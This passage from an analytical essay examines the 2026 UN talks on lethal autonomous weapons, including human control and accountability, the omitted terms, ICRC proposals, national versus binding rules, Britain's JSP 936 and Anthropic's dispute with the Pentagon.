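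| A human decision on each attack | None | The whole idea |

The draft supported tracing best, because it would require training for the same people it holds responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures and called users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Training doesn't guarantee understanding, as the Patriot crews showed, but requiring it would reduce the risk that only the engineers, and not the commanders, understand a weapon.

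The draft met the tracking condition less well. Limits on area and time reduce the number of facts that a weapon can get wrong, but they don't make it respond to any of them. Under the draft, states would also have to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone set to disable itself after two hours would meet this requirement even if nobody could recall it when a ceasefire began.

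### What states agreed in September 2026

The experts' group adopted its final report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gives the date as 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

In den Bosch presented the report to the treaty's parties the following week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report defines these weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance. It also contains measures on risk and accountability. Speech-recognition software produces the UN's transcripts, so they are good evidence of what delegates argued but weaker evidence of their exact wording.

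The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose. A weapon falls outside it if people have chosen the specific targets, or a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record on the last evening that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined such a group themselves, as with a particular military formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the definition covers the system. It therefore covers the radar-hunting drone, whose commander chooses a signal and not particular vehicles.

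The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Bangladesh had wanted the wording "a group of specific targets" so that human control would extend to each target, not only to a category. Ireland was concerned that the longer a weapon operates, the less an operator's original assessment of a target can be relied on. If officers identify a column of tanks on a road and launch a weapon that searches for it for two hours, they have chosen the group but can't know what will be on the road when the weapon arrives. The chair's explanation addresses much of Bangladesh's concern but not Ireland's.

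Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others also insisted on removing references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and on narrowing the text from international law in general to humanitarian law. Removing "ethical considerations" cut the draft's most direct link to the human moral reasons that a weapon is supposed to track. That leaves the law, and a weapon can comply with the law without following a commander's decision to be more careful than the law requires.

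The position of the word "human" may matter too. Before the changes, Human Rights Watch's statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked states to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The Turkish delegate and In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment", which suggests that the word now applies only to judgment. A state could then argue that software may exercise control.

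Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control over a weapon. Roorda and other defenders of planning could accept the second point. For Asaro and Sharkey, that point confirms that the report doesn't require what they consider essential.

### Four missing words

The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A June 2026 draft did, but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted report mentions none of the four. In den Bosch said on 3 September that some delegations didn't see these as agreed terms of humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United Nations also recorded Australia's related point that it is difficult to use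 terms that have separate technical meanings.

This objection has some merit. An engineer may call a classifier explainable because software can highlight the part of a picture that produced its answer, while a lawyer may want to know why attacking the vehicle in the picture was justified. But negotiators could have addressed this by defining the words, as In den Bosch tried to do on 3 September.

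Without the four terms, it is harder to require states to show that a weapon tracks what it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon to be verifiably responsive, and testers can't verify this if they can't predict how the weapon behaves when the facts change. Predictability and reliability don't amount to tracking, though, as the example of the radar-hunting drone shows. The Lieber Institute article treats the four terms as a threshold for delegation, under which an operator should hand a task to a machine only if they can anticipate how the machine will do it and account afterwards for how it did.

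Traceability means that people can reconstruct how a system reached a result, while tracing requires that someone accept answering for it. The adopted report still requires, in In den Bosch's summary, that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use similar wording when they require someone "in a position to understand". In den Bosch doesn't say who must understand the weapons, though, so the requirement might be met even if only the manufacturer does and the commander who answers for a strike does not. Losing traceability also makes it harder to explain a strike to the victims later.

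Soldiers who serve beside autonomous weapons lose most from the omission of "predictable" and "explainable" from the report. Predictability supports one of the two kinds of trust that Roff and Danks distinguish, and explainability could support the other. Including the words would not have guaranteed either property, because the report is non-binding and the June draft asked only that weapons be "adequately" predictable and explainable. But it would have given soldiers and their governments an agreed standard to cite against a manufacturer.

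### The Red Cross's proposal and the duty to verify

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

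The other addition would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren an hour later. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and attack, so the restriction deals with part of the problem of changing facts.

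Neither proposal would necessarily ban the radar-hunting drone, because it targets military radars rather than people, even though its attack will probably kill the radar's crew. Asaro and Sparrow would see little moral difference between a drone that targets three soldiers and one that targets the vehicle they are sitting in. The ICRC's limit is easier to enforce than theirs, because inspectors can examine a weapon's target profile, but it does less to protect people from being killed when the target is an object.

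The ICRC also says that only people can make the legal judgments an attack requires. They must therefore satisfy themselves, before activation, that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. Sari thinks this is impossible for a weapon that selects its own targets. He divides the existing legal duty to verify a target into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
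3. Decide whether the target is legally a military objective.
4. Confirm that the object about to be struck is that target.

People who launch a Harpy, a radar-seeking munition, have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and stored their signals in its library. But they can't confirm a particular radar as a target, because the weapon hasn't found one yet. The Harpy confirms the target itself, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting. Sari argues that if the law reserved every such judgment for humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't draw.

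The ICRC could reply that a commander needs good grounds to expect every strike to be lawful, but does not need to know each target. Its limits on area, time and target type are meant to make that expectation reasonable. This reply works when the weapon is used over an empty desert but not over a village, and the tracking condition has roughly the same implication.

Sari describes three ways to carry out the duties that arise after a weapon is activated. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems can't assess proportionality well. Or it can break off an attack that would require a judgment it can't make, such as when it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby. This last option needs the least advanced technology, but a commander would have to accept many abandoned attacks, and it only works if the weapon can detect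 civilians.

### Binding rules or national guidelines

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but said states should choose its forms and methods themselves. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. The United States argued similarly in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that the technology could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, both countries favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

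Austria replied that differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when doing so makes those states safer, and that delay may allow the technology to overtake their existing agreements. According to ThePrint, others think new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

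Existing law clearly forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. The law is less clear about when a person must verify a target, as the disagreement between Sari and the ICRC shows. If each state chooses its own form of control, states could disagree about whether a drone that nobody can contact after launch is controlled. Russia's later V2U drones appear to be weapons of this kind. National guidelines would not resolve the disagreement, nor would a treaty that used the word "control" without explaining it.

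The numbers of states on each side need care, because the sources count answers to different questions:

| When (2026) | Number | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| August | Over 70 states, including 66 CCW parties | Negotiating on the basis of the Geneva text |
| Early September | 76 states, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations |
| October | 163 states | A resolution of a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument |
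| Before the November conference | 7 states | A formal proposal to launch negotiations there |

The August figures come from Stop Killer Robots (2026) and the September ones from Human Rights Watch. Seventy of the treaty's 128 parties, about 55 per cent, wanted negotiations. The 163 states voted in a body open to every UN member, and voting for a resolution commits a government to less than declaring itself ready to negotiate does. None of these totals could decide the matter in Geneva, where a single party can block an agreement.

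The review conference in November did not adopt the proposal by the seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). The Associated Press reported that states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Anews, the mandate lets the experts' group develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

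The mandate requires the group to develop an instrument rather than only continue discussions, but it leaves the main disagreement unresolved. Türkiye had already said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and any state that still holds this view in 2028 can prevent one.

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence has kept some of the ideas that were dropped from the Geneva report. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, covers all military AI, not only weapons. Principles into Practice says that JSP 936 requires staff who work with AI to have suitable qualifications and experience, so that they understand a system's behaviour and limits. It also emphasises transparent and explainable design, and requires people to assess a system's performance and risks throughout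 its life.

These rules address Roff and Danks's worry more directly than the Geneva report does, because they connect explainability with an operator's ability to predict what a system will do. They resemble two of the remedies in Roff and Danks's slides, training and a better development process, but in this summary they don't provide for a handler. A qualified engineer at headquarters could satisfy the staffing rule even if an infantry platoon didn't know where it was safe to stand.

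The summary also does not mention a person who must both understand a system and answer for its effects, so an organisation could follow these rules and still fail the tracing condition. Britain could fix this by requiring a named officer to accept responsibility before each deployment. JSP 936 is national guidance, so it does not restrict an opponent's weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its models, and their use in fully autonomous weapons is one of the matters in dispute. According to Lyngaas, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic" over its demand for limits, and the two sides were in a legal battle in May 2026.

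The Pentagon's public position on military AI, as on Maven, is that humans make the lethal decisions. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, thinks its dispute with Anthropic is mainly about speed. In his view, the Pentagon has chosen to adopt AI as fast as it can despite the danger.

A contract can matter this much because the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. A company can refuse uses that a government considers lawful. This is open to the democratic objection that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But a developer may know about weaknesses in its model that the armed forces haven't discovered.

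Tracing requires an officer who accepts responsibility for the weapon to know how its model can fail. A contract that bans a use prevents harm from that use only while the company remains the supplier. A duty to disclose the model's known failures to the officer who approves its use would address the lack of understanding more directly, and the government would still decide which weapons to deploy. Even full disclosure might not be enough if the model's own developers can't reliably predict its behavior. The officer's best-informed decision could then be to keep the model out of the weapon.
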